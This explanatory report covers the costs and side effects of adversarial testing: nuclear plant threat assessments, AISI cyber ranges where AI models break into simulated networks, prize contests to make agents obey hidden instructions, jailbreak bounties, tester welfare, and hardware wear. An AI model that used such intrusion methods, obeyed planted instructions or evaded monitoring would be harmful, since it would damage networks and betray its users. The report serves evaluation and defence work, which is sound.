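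NRC officials denied that the industry's objections had caused the changes. They told GAO that the analysts had reconsidered the intelligence and which defences it was reasonable to require. GAO didn't claim to have disproved this, but it concluded that the process "created the appearance" that the NRC had based changes on what the industry considered feasible instead of on the terrorist threat. Danielle Brian of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight went further, telling Congress that GAO's review showed "inappropriate influence" by the industry (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*).

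GAO's published evidence supports its own, narrower conclusion. Soon after meeting industry representatives, the analysts made changes that the industry wanted, but new intelligence could have led them to the same decision. However, the NRC's justification relies on what it is reasonable to require, which depends on cost and on what guards can do, not on which weapons terrorists can obtain. By the NRC's own account, therefore, considerations other than the threat influenced how it described the threat.

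The five commissioners who head the NRC made further cuts, removing two weapons that the analysts had concluded terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant. The commissioners didn't think a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against these weapons. GAO accepted that they were entitled to make this judgement, but criticised them for making it without explicit criteria, such as a limit on cost. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations.

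If the NRC removes a plausible weapon from its official list of threats, the mock attackers can't use it, and a plant can pass without any defence against it. It may be sensible not to make a company pay for that defence, but somebody then has to decide whether the police or the military will provide it, and this is harder if the weapon is no longer on the list. The NRC also keeps the detailed list secret, so the public can't tell what a plant had to defeat to pass.

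The mock attacks also had problems. In one that GAO observed, information about the planned scenario leaked, which may have helped the guards perform better. The NRC said that plants had generally done well, but by November 2005 it had tested only 20 of the 65 sites under the new programme. GAO considered one site's ability to defend itself "at best questionable".

The NRC changed the process that GAO had criticised. GAO later recorded that the threat analysts would give senior managers their initial assessment before seeking outside comments, and that a different branch would be the first to evaluate those comments. This makes it easier to see whether a weapon came off the list because terrorists were unlikely to have it or because defending against it cost too much.

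The commissioners also approved mock attacks that go beyond the design basis threat, but only for plants that volunteer and have clearly defeated the first two assaults. Those plants may learn a good deal from facing a stronger attacker, but these attacks won't show how badly weaker plants would do against one.

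## What does it cost to test an AI model against attackers?

Testing an AI model costs less than testing a power station or a military command. Testers have to build an environment for the attack, run the model, pay any human attackers, judge the results and keep the test up to date. They publish prices for model use and the amounts of some prizes, but they generally describe the work of building, judging and updating without saying what it cost.

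The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, in which the model attacks a simulated company network, are the best-documented example. In a prize contest, people attack the model instead, and most of the money is spent on people rather than computing.

### Two simulated company networks

The Last Ones, the 32-step range that would take an expert about 20 hours, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The range has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI usually averages ten runs per model, each with up to 100 million tokens.

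AISI planted the weaknesses in The Last Ones for the attacker to find, but planted none in Zero Energy, the harder range it reported on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the range as having three separately managed groups of Windows machines, for office work, administration and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on each machine looks for malicious activity.

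The model starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no password for it. To win, it must recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research machines, which would give it control of them. AISI tells the model only the goal.

### Why a range takes months to build

AISI began with simpler tests, capture-the-flag challenges, in which an attacker breaks into a server to find a hidden piece of text. A typical challenge runs on a handful of containers (lightweight, isolated software environments), and every container can communicate with all the others. Public challenges also come with a free human baseline, because hundreds of people may have tried them. The drawback is that many of those people have posted their solutions online.

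In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Ghanem explained why a realistic network takes much more work. It needs firewalls between its sections, several operating systems, and clues that make sense together, such as a document on one machine that describes another part of the network. Programs that assemble ranges automatically are poor at this. Existing ranges didn't suit AISI either, because they were mostly designed to train people or to test older kinds of AI.

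AISI therefore ran many virtual machines on powerful physical servers instead of renting or buying a ready-made product. This gave it close control over the network, but someone still had to design and configure everything. According to Ghanem, the people who can do this are usually busy defending real networks, which is probably a better use of their time.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI hasn't said what it cost, and the cost can't be estimated from the five months without knowing how many people worked on it.

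### The price of a run

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The price of running The Last Ones varies even more. AISI puts a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download. DeepSeek's model also made less progress. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the two Chinese models through other suppliers, so it may have paid a different amount.

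At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, a human expert would cost $3,000 for 20 hours on The Last Ones, about 35 times the price of an Opus run. AISI has not published what it pays experts.

Low prices let testers repeat a test often enough to trust the result, though they don't always do so. One version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance more than one time in three. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At Opus prices, those runs would cost about $3,600 per version.

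The price of model use leaves out a good deal, however, such as the server space that each copy of the range needs. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours come to about 185 hours, but AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over just four days in November, so it probably had at least two copies running at once.

Testers also have to restore the network after every run. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using progress another model had already made. In a range, such leftover progress would make the second model look better than it is. The network copies also have to keep agents off the live internet, and the blogger Simon Willison notes that AISI's did not always do so in July 2026.

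Some runs fail for technical reasons, and testers have to pay to repeat them. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, reran every attempt in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes. The number of runs also roughly doubles if testers follow CSET's suggestion to always test a model with and without its safeguards, to measure how much the safeguards help.

### What the ranges leave out

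Nobody defends The Last Ones, and an attacker who sets off an alarm faces no penalty. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigates alerts or removes the intruder. At a company with a security team, 15 hours would give defenders a fair amount of time to notice the intrusion.

This omission matters because avoiding detection seems to be one of models' weakest skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 100% of the company's individual network-attack challenges but only 52% of its evasion challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 94% and 51%, so the newer model had hardly improved at evasion, which a range without defenders doesn't test. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Zero Energy is a hardened network too, but the two organisations presumably mean different levels of protection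 by "hardened".

Ghanem said in February 2025 that an agent's ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing to check, and that AISI planned to include defensive tools. Adding people who respond to alarms is harder. RAND argues that tests now need active defenders and warns that including them makes tests "significantly more complex and expensive", but doesn't say by how much.

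The way AISI builds its ranges can also weaken their defences. In Zero Energy, AISI switched off several Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets, because they worked badly on virtual machines nested inside other machines. This may have made the models' task easier, since their goal was to steal a login secret.

A mistake in the network's router also helped the models. It let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The test therefore doesn't show whether they could have reached those machines by the route AISI intended. Based on the median costs, repeating all 23 completed runs with the router fixed would cost about $6,700 in model use, which AISI could reasonably afford.

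Other omissions may make Zero Energy harder than a real network. It has no employees who might click on a bad link and no forgotten old machines. It also lacks cloud services, which most organisations now rely on and which could help either side. Zorz adds that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. The 100% success rate doesn't measure GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of breaking into a typical company.

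### How soon did models outgrow each range?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. A newer version later became the first to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI responded with a series of harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the hardest so far. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tried them, about seven months after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

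Testers learn most from a range when some attempts succeed and others fail. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the Astra models succeeded every time, so testers could see a large jump in ability but not how far beyond this range the new models could go. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 78% to 100%.

AISI can still use the range, The Last Ones, to compare the price of an attack across models. The attack cost 39% as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra, and a falling price matters to defenders because more criminals can afford the attack. AISI can also use the range to compare weaker models by counting how many of the 32 steps they complete. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. From results like this, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months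 behind the leading closed ones.

Keeping a range realistic is a separate job from keeping it difficult. Zero Energy's software had last been updated before September 2026, so the network was at least two months behind when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked it in November. That may be realistic for many companies, but the gap will grow if nobody updates the range. However, an update can close a route that earlier models used, which makes their scores hard to compare with later models' scores.

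AISI faces the same choice with its shorter hacking tasks. It has 96 but used an older set of 70 to compare models over time. The tests also have to be repeated, because developers keep changing their models and safeguards and, as CSET points out, a red-team exercise assesses a model only at one moment. AISI has published no figure for the cost of this upkeep.

### Who judges the results?

A computer can easily check whether a model has recovered the right password or completed a step, which is a large advantage of cyber ranges, but testers learn little from these checks about why a model failed. A model that stalls at step 11 may not know how to attack the next machine, or it may have lost track of a long plan. Someone has to read the log to find out which. The median Zero Energy run involved 73.1 million tokens, and although much of that was probably the same text reread many times, nobody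 could review a dozen such runs closely without help. For sets of hundreds or thousands of runs, AISI has used AI graders to summarise where agents get stuck.

Harmful or careless behaviour is harder to judge than a break-in. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by government bodies from several countries of whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The test used 158 tasks, two agents and nine languages. If both agents did every task in every language, they produced 2,844 records to judge, each containing the agent's reasoning, actions and final answer. Two AI models judged the records, and then human annotators judged them too. Assuming ten minutes per record, the human judging alone would take 474 hours.

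The grading rules also needed some thought. An agent that met a hidden malicious instruction failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused to do the user's harmless task. If a request was ambiguous, asking a question counted as a pass. The human annotators could see the AI judges' verdicts as they worked. This probably saved time, but it may also have made them more likely to agree with the judges, and an independent check would cost more.

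None of these testers has published the cost of judging, and token counts can exclude it too. McFadyen and colleagues used a small AI model to grade answers on two of their benchmarks but left its tokens out of their reported budgets.

### An illustrative budget for a cyber range

Suppose an institute builds a range similar to Zero Energy. Every figure below is invented except the $168 for model use.

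| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | | |
| Building | Five people for five months, at $15,000 each per month | $375,000 |
| Outside security review | One contract | $40,000 |
| Human trials | Five experts for 40 hours each, at $150 an hour | $30,000 |
| Servers | One purchase | $55,000 |
| *Total fixed cost* | | *$500,000* |
| **Per run** | | |
| Model use | Median for GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |
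| Electricity and resetting | | $32 |
| Reviewing the log | Two expert hours at $150 | $300 |
| *Total per run* | | *$500* |

If $F$ is the fixed cost, $v$ the cost of each run and $N$ the number of runs, the average cost per run is

$$C(N)=\frac{F}{N}+v$$

With 12 runs for each model, the average falls as follows:

| Models tested | Runs | Average cost per run | Share spent on model use |
|---|---|---|---|
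| 1 | 12 | $42,167 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 36 | $14,389 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 120 | $4,667 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 1,200 | $917 | 18.3% |

An institute that tests one model spends about $506,000, of which only about $2,000 is for model use, so free access from OpenAI would barely reduce the total. The total per-run costs match the fixed costs only after 1,000 runs, and a range that becomes too easy for models in its first month is unlikely to be used that many times.

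Updating a range may be better value than replacing it. If the institute could make the range hard enough for another 36 runs for $100,000, each run would cost $3,278, compared with $14,389 if it had to build a new range for every three models. This assumes that the updated range still tests something new, since a test can become less useful as models and their developers become familiar with it.

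Human defenders would add a cost that reuse doesn't reduce, because they have to be there for every run. Two analysts at $100 an hour each would add $3,080 to a 15.4-hour run and $8,520 to a 42.6-hour run, the median length for GPT-6 Astra. Even after 1,200 runs, the 15.4-hour runs would cost an average of $3,997 each instead of $917. An AI defender would probably be much cheaper, but the institute would then have to show that the AI behaved like a real security team.

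### Paying people to attack a model

Developers can pay human attackers by the hour or offer them prizes for success. Gray Swan, which tests models for the leading AI developers, offers prizes in a public contest called the Arena. It relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Contestants tried to make AI agents obey instructions they had hidden in places such as web pages and forum posts. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until early November.

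The prize pool is only part of the cost of such a contest. Gray Swan also builds the simulated websites and tools, attacks them itself to check that an agent can't escape, hires outsiders to do the same, and watches what the agents do during the contest. It hasn't said how much this work costs.

Prizes appeal to sponsors because unsuccessful attempts cost them little beyond computing, and contestants aren't paid for the hours they spend on those attempts. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to defeat a new set of filters on its Claude model, and estimated that participants spent 3,700 hours trying. It paid four winners a total of $55,000, which is about $15 for each hour that all participants spent, while a security expert would charge many times that rate.

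A bug bounty is similar, but pays for each valid report instead of ranking contestants. Anthropic had earlier offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every forbidden question. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic report that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying and nobody fully succeeded. Their attempts were useful evidence and inexpensive to obtain. The quality of the attempts is hard to judge, though, because people who expect to fail may not try for long and the most skilled attackers may have better-paid work.

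Cheap labor may also be getting harder to find. When Gray Swan opened the Arena in 2024, its best contestant was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, and clever contestants could usually defeat even the strongest models within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge, because the attacker must set up web pages, files or messages for the agent to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this.

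The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people interested. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best contestants to join paid projects. This training is another cost that the prize pool doesn't include. The Pentagon's red teams also have trouble keeping people.

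Some tests can't be open to everyone, so Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted testers who have signed confidentiality agreements. These limits shrink the pool of testers further and probably make each tester more expensive. Prizes also don't suit a developer who needs a particular kind of attack by a particular date. That developer has to hire someone, and expert AI red-teaming has no standard published hourly rate.

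### Harm to testers

People who test chatbots may spend their working day reading about child abuse, suicide or torture. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that this work can damage testers' mental health in ways that differ from the harm to content moderators, who review what other people have posted. Testers have to imagine being an abuser or a terrorist, write what that person would write, and keep trying until they get the model to produce something harmful.

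Pendse and colleagues compare red-teamers with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and look at how people in those jobs protect themselves. Actors, for example, may use a routine to step out of a disturbing role after a performance. The comparison suggests some sensible protections for employers to try, but Pendse and colleagues didn't survey red-teamers or test the protections on them, so their paper can't show how many testers suffer harm, how badly, or which protection works best.

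The essay *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System* (2024), by Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, calls on computer scientists and social scientists to study who does red-teaming, under what conditions and with what psychological effects. It draws on the history of content moderation, in which companies relied on large numbers of poorly protected workers long before researchers understood what the work did to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing from experience at Microsoft, recommend that testers have mental health support and be able to stop when they need to.

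Employers can estimate the cost of protecting testers, though nobody has measured the benefit. If a tester spends four hours of a 40-hour week on breaks, counselling and discussion with colleagues, each remaining hour of testing costs about 11% more. A contest organiser can avoid most of this expense by treating contestants as volunteers, but the contestants then have to look after themselves.

With automated red-teaming, testers read fewer answers because they need to check only the doubtful or most serious cases. But a larger share of what they read may be disturbing, so an employer who measures strain only by hours worked or answers read could underestimate it.

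## How does repeated attack wear out a physical system?

Attacking a chatbot does not change the model, but repeated attacks can wear out a physical system. After a month of dodging simulated missiles, a drone may have a weaker battery, looser joints and a cracked wing. It may then fail a test it would have passed when new, and its owner may have to replace it.

The Department of Defense treats this wear only as a possibility, and no published study appears to have measured how much faster adversarial tests wear out an autonomous machine than ordinary tests do. Related evidence comes from metal fatigue engineering, fighter jets that play the enemy in training, and robot arms in long ordinary tests.

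### Why hostile tests are harder on hardware

In a routine test, a self-driving truck might brake from 20 metres per second to a stop over 80 metres. If a tester pushes a dummy into the road, the truck may have only 20 metres to stop. It has to slow down four times as sharply, which puts about four times the braking force on the tyres and suspension. The brakes absorb the same energy in two seconds instead of eight, so they have less time to shed the heat.

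Motors and batteries also wear out, because heat ages the insulation in motors and the chemicals in batteries. The heat from electrical resistance rises with the square of the current, so a drone that draws twice its usual current to escape a pursuer produces four times as much of this heat. A robot arm that pushes against an obstacle may draw a large current without moving. A collision can bend or break a part immediately, and an attacker who takes over an industrial controller can damage the machinery it runs.

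Some attacks cause hardly any wear. False position signals might lead a drone gently off course, and jamming might make it land early. A tester therefore has to estimate wear for each scenario.

Aircraft designers similarly predict the loads on an airframe from the hours it will spend on each kind of mission, such as training, reconnaissance or air combat, according to AFGROW's *Section 2.4.2. Usage*, part of a handbook on aircraft structures. A programme of hostile tests changes the mix of missions, so the designers' estimate of service life may no longer apply.

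### How engineers calculate fatigue

Metal can crack under a load far too small to break it in one go, if the load comes and goes often enough. Engineers call this fatigue, and count each rise and fall of the load as a cycle. For a drone's wing, a cycle might be one sharp turn. Basquin's relation gives the number of cycles $N$ that a part can survive at load $S$:

$$N(S)=C\,S^{-m}$$

The constants $C$ and $m$ depend on the material and the shape of the part. If $m$ is 4, doubling the load cuts the number of cycles to a sixteenth.

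Real machines experience a mixture of loads. Miner's rule adds up the damage by dividing the number of cycles at each load, $n_i$, by the number that the part could survive at that load alone:

$$D=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

The rule predicts failure when $D$ reaches 1.

Suppose a wing joint can survive a million cycles at its normal load, and $m$ is 4. At 1.5 times the normal load, it survives only about 198,000 cycles, because $1.5^4$ is about 5.06. If an adversarial test programme runs 20% of cycles at the higher load, the average damage per cycle is $0.8+0.2\times5.06$, or about 1.81 times the normal amount. The joint then fails after about 552,000 cycles, 55% of its normal life, and the higher-load cycles cause 56% of the damage.

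A test manager can express this wear as a cost. Suppose each drone costs \$200,000 and lasts 1,000 hours in routine flying, and the joint is the first part to fail. Routine tests then cost \$200 per flying hour in wear, and the hostile programme costs about \$363. A programme of 2,000 flying hours would need two drones for routine tests or four for hostile ones. In practice it would need more, because nobody should fly a drone until its predicted point of failure.

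These figures depend heavily on $m$, which is often about 3 for welded steel and can be much higher for smooth machined parts. With the same mixture of loads, the joint would keep 68% of its normal life if $m$ were 3, but only 17% if $m$ were 8. Small errors in the load matter too, since a load 10% higher than the engineers assumed does 46% more damage when $m$ is 4.

Miner's rule also ignores the order of the loads. A single heavy load can squeeze the metal around the tip of a crack and slow the crack's growth for a while, so two wings that take the same loads in different orders may not last equally long. Apparently identical parts under identical loads can also last for very different lengths of time. Basquin's relation works best when the part springs back from each load and the loads are repeated many thousands of times. It doesn't describe a crash that bends the wing, a battery that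 loses capacity or a motor that burns out.

For these reasons, air forces check the calculation against measurements and inspections. Some fighters carry strain gauges, which record how much the structure stretches under load, so engineers can estimate the damage to each aircraft instead of relying on its flying hours.

### Fighters that play the enemy

The US Navy has long used F-16s as enemy aircraft at Top Gun, its school for fighter pilots. In August 1991, cracks in the jets forced it to cancel a class after one week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disabled Jets Ground Top Gun Class* (1991). The cracks were invisible to the naked eye and were in the bulkheads, internal walls that carry much of the stress in flight. A Navy pilot who asked not to be named said that 13 of 14 F-16s had them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *F-16s Show Cracks; School’s Out for Top Gun Pilots*.

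Most of the Navy's F-16s at the time were F-16Ns, a version with a stronger, lighter airframe. The Navy began receiving them in the mid-1980s and retired them early, in 1994. The War Zone, a military news site, attributes their metal fatigue to the strain of air combat manoeuvres.

But the Air Force had found similar cracks in many of its 1,800 F-16s, most of which weren't used to play the enemy. It didn't consider the cracks a safety risk and kept the aircraft flying under a strict maintenance programme. The F-16 may have been prone to cracks in that part of its structure regardless of how it was used. To find out how much playing the enemy contributed, an engineer would need to compare cracks per flying hour in the two fleets, but the news reports don't give flying hours.

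The Navy still flies F-16s to simulate enemy aircraft, and pays to keep them airworthy. Seapower's *NAVAIR Extends Life of F-16 Adversary Aircraft* describes one modification that adds more than 500 hours to an F-16A's fatigue life and prepares it for another that adds 3,750. At an assumed 250 flying hours a year, the first would add about two years of service and the second another 15. NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys and supports aircraft, reported in February 2026 that it had set up a depot to inspect and repair the structures of F-16s acquired from the Air Force. This took 18 months, and a project manager said most such depots take five years or more.

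The F-22 is the Air Force's best fighter for air combat, but the service had only 186 in 2018, and on average just 80 were available for operations in fiscal year 2016. F-22 pilots train to defeat larger numbers of enemy aircraft, so each pilot needs others to fly 145 to 171 sorties a year as the enemy, compared with 45 to 73 for a pilot of the older F-15C. Hawaii had no other aircraft nearby to play the enemy, so its F-22s did so in 55% of their sorties, according to an Air Force memo cited in GAO's *Force Structure* (2018).

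The squadron therefore flew about 2.2 sorties for every one in which an F-22 pilot could practise the aircraft's own role. The enemy sorties were also expensive, as fiscal year 2016 costs show:

| Aircraft | Cost per flying hour |
|---|---|
| F-22 | \$61,726 |
| F-16 | \$19,168 |
| T-38 training jet | \$8,946 |

An hour in a T-38 cost about a seventh as much as an hour in an F-22 and put no wear on the F-22 fleet. However, a T-38 is much less like an advanced enemy fighter than an F-22 is. The Air Force has since told GAO that it uses more outside aircraft to play the enemy, and GAO considers its recommendation on this to be implemented.

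The F-22 case shows how playing the enemy can use up a scarce aircraft's flying time, but it doesn't measure fatigue. GAO counted sorties and did not report the loads on the airframes. Officials said that pilots playing the enemy don't fly the F-22 as they would in combat, so those sorties may have been harder or easier on the aircraft than others. GAO found that engines needed overhauls sooner than expected after flying hours rose in 2014, but it didn't attribute the extra hours to sorties flown as the enemy. Some maintenance has little to do with how pilots fly the aircraft, such as repairing its stealth coating, which lasts eight to ten years, or two to three years less when exposed to heat, humidity and salt.

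### Overheating and breakdowns in robots

Robot arms are cheap enough for researchers to run them until something goes wrong. For *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built stations where arms test AI models around the clock with very little human help. They had one arm, which cost less than \$3,500, try to open a drawer 450 times over about 11 hours, with the same AI model controlling it throughout. Its scores were steady for the first 350 attempts but fell after about eight hours.

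Zhou and colleagues attribute the arm's loss of performance to overheated motors. They now pause for 20 minutes every six hours to let them cool, which takes up about 5% of the time. Scores were consistent over two months of operation, so the arm apparently recovered most of its performance when it cooled down. In another run, an arm had to put a plastic eggplant in a sink. Its motors failed in many of the 50 attempts because it hit its surroundings too hard. An attacker who could steer the arm might cause such impacts on purpose.

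Larger fleets give a rough idea of how often hardware breaks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers 96 robots that made 9,834 task attempts. Of the 30 faults, 19 began with a computer or network problem. Nine began with the chassis, joints, battery or sensors, or about one for every 1,100 attempts. These nine faults occurred on six robots. If hardware faults struck robots at random, they would be this concentrated less than 1% of the time. A few robots were probably in worse condition than the rest, or had a harder job.

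*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) compared two rules for handling failures by a small homemade robot arm as it moved a cube into a tray and back. Under the first rule, the arm kept trying as long as the cube was within reach. Under the second, it asked a person for help after two failures in a row. As a stand-in for wear, the study measured joint travel, the total angle through which the joints turn, on each attempt. Joint travel came to 7,690 degrees per success under the first rule and 8,326 under the second.

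They acknowledge that they haven't yet compared joint travel with the current or temperature of the motors. Joint travel would be a particularly poor measure of wear in a hostile test, because it counts a gentle swing through 90 degrees the same as a violent one that ends against the table. In Basquin's relation, the size of the load matters most. In the wing joint example, a measure that only counted cycles would miss the entire 81% increase in damage.

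None of these researchers attacked their robots, so their results can't show how much wear an attack adds. Counting breakdowns would be a slow way to measure this. If hostile tests doubled the rate of hardware faults from the one in 1,100 attempts seen in the fleet of 96, researchers would need about 25,000 hostile attempts and 25,000 ordinary ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could learn more from a smaller experiment that recorded motor temperature, current, battery capacity and structural loads on matched robots, half of which faced attacks. Experiments on drones and self-driving vehicles could follow the same plan but would cost more.

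### Targets that testers expect to lose

A live missile test can destroy the equipment that stands in for the enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 750 aerial target flights a year, at a total cost of about \$220 million. The target was destroyed in about 200 of these flights, or 27%.

Some aerial targets can land and fly again if the missile fired at them misses or carries no warhead. Others, such as the supersonic GQM-163A Coyote, which imitates an anti-ship missile, fly only once. The Congressional Research Service's *Aerial Targets* (2024) reports that Congress gave the Air Force, Army and Navy a combined \$276.4 million for target programmes in fiscal year 2024, more than two-thirds of it to the Navy.

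If a target costs $P$ and each flight destroys it with probability $q$, the average cost per flight is $qP$, not counting fuel, recovery and repairs. For a target that flies only once, that cost is the full price. The Air Force's BQM-167A, a small reusable target, costs more than \$1 million, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Interested In New, Lower-Cost Aerial Targets*. At \$1 million and the 27% loss rate from 2005, the average cost would be about \$270,000 per flight.

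Full-size targets are harder to replace. The Air Force has only one type, the QF-16, which is a retired F-16 that flies by remote control. Boeing converted 127 F-16s and finished in 2022. In 2017, DOT&E wanted the Air Force to keep buying at least 25 a year. If tests destroyed that many each year, all 127 would last about five years.

In its fiscal year 2024 report, DOT&E warned that there were too few full-size targets to assess how lethal air-launched missiles were, and that planned tests might use few or none. With so few, a missile's maker can still show that the missile hits a small drone, but has less evidence about what it would do to a bomber. The previous year, DOT&E also asked for faster small boats and for ship electronics to destroy in tests. Its lists of shortages don't give prices for individual targets.

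Testers can save a target by stopping the attack just before it succeeds, but they learn nothing about the last stage. The Navy usually sets an unarmed torpedo to pass safely above or below the target submarine, so it can't evaluate the final approach and impact. According to DOT&E, the Navy is now considering using submarines that will soon leave service as targets that a torpedo can hit.

### How wear distorts the results

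A regulator or buyer wants to know how a particular design behaves, but after enough hostile tests, the test vehicle may behave differently than it did when new. If its brakes have faded and an attack makes it hit a dummy, the collision may be due more to the brakes than to the software.

The order of the tests can make this worse. Suppose a new vehicle fails 10% of routine tests and 30% of hostile ones, and each test adds 0.2 percentage points to its chance of failing the next. The testers run 50 tests of each kind:

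| | Routine failures | Hostile failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vehicle | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| All routine tests first | 15% | 45% | 30 points |
| Random order | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

If the routine tests come first, the hostile tests run on a more worn vehicle, and the attacks appear 50% more harmful than they are. Running the tests in random order spreads the wear evenly, so the measured difference between the two failure rates is correct on average. But random order can't correct the rates themselves, which are both still 10 percentage points too high for a new vehicle.

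With only a few tests, a random order can also be uneven by chance. Telrandhe and Sharma therefore plan to divide their sessions into blocks and randomise the order within each block, to keep hot motors, changes in lighting and wear from skewing the comparison. Their first five sessions show why a mixed order helps. They had to refit the arm's wrist after two sessions, one under each rule. The arm succeeded more often under the first rule both before the refit (81% of attempts, against 71% under the second) and after it (75% and 80% in two sessions, against 60% in one), so the refit doesn't explain the difference. Five sessions are still too few to show that the first rule is better.

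To estimate how much a vehicle has changed, testers can repeat a standard run without any attack, say after every ten tests. Zhou and colleagues discovered the overheating in a similar way, by repeatedly testing the same AI model on the same task. If the score drops, testers can let the vehicle cool, inspect it, repair it or switch to a spare. They also need to inspect for damage that doesn't affect performance yet, such as the hidden cracks in the Navy's F-16s.

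Spare vehicles solve part of the problem but add another source of variation, because no two are exactly alike. If one drone does all the routine tests and another does all the hostile ones, a badly made battery in the second could be mistaken for the effect of an attack, so each drone should do some of both kinds of test.

The way testers handle breakdowns can also bias the result. AutoEval automatically reruns any attempt in which a motor fails and leaves the original attempt out of the score. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare AI models without penalising them for a cheap arm. But suppose an arm under attack succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, fails in 20 and breaks down in the other 20. Leaving out the breakdowns raises its success rate from 60% to 75%, and if the attack caused them, the score omits the attack's most serious effect.

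Testers sometimes have good reason to attack a worn vehicle, since customers will use vehicles that are several years old. A drone might resist an attack when new but fail after 500 hours of use, when a weak battery leaves it too little power to escape. To check this, testers can put 500 hours of normal use on one drone and then attack it alongside a new one. If they only have a drone worn out by earlier attacks, they can't tell whether normal use would have weakened it in the same way.

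## Can a test harm live systems or outsiders?

Testers can plan for wear on a vehicle they own. They take a different kind of risk when they attack the live network of a factory or bank, or when the attack reaches people who never agreed to take part.

### Scans that moved machinery

Network tests often begin with a ping sweep, in which a program sends a short message to every address to see which machines reply. Office computers handle this easily. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes two sweeps of industrial networks that went wrong. During one, a nine-foot robotic arm whose controller was on standby suddenly swung through 180 degrees. The one person in the room was out of its reach. The other sweep, run to take an inventory of a chip factory's network, froze a production system and ruined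 \$50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

In a third case, a gas company hired consultants to test its office network. They carelessly strayed into a part of the network connected directly to the pipeline control system, and they locked that system up. The company couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Duggan doesn't name the companies or give dates. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) repeats all three cases but cites only Duggan, so it doesn't confirm them independently. It also describes a failure with a fuller public record. In August 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had to shut down a reactor by hand after controllers stopped responding and two water pumps failed. The controllers had backups, but on the same network. Engineers later found that the devices crashed when they received too much network traffic. NIST doesn't link the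 failure to a security test, but a scan can produce that much traffic.

Industrial controllers stay in service much longer than office computers, so their processors are often generations out of date and easy to overload. Their networks can also be slow. A tester may run a port scan, which tries up to 65,535 numbered entry points on each machine. At about 60 bytes per try, a full scan of one machine sends about 31 million bits. A modern office network can carry that in a fraction of a second, but a line that carries 9,600 bits per second would be busy for about 55 minutes, which could delay an order to close a valve.

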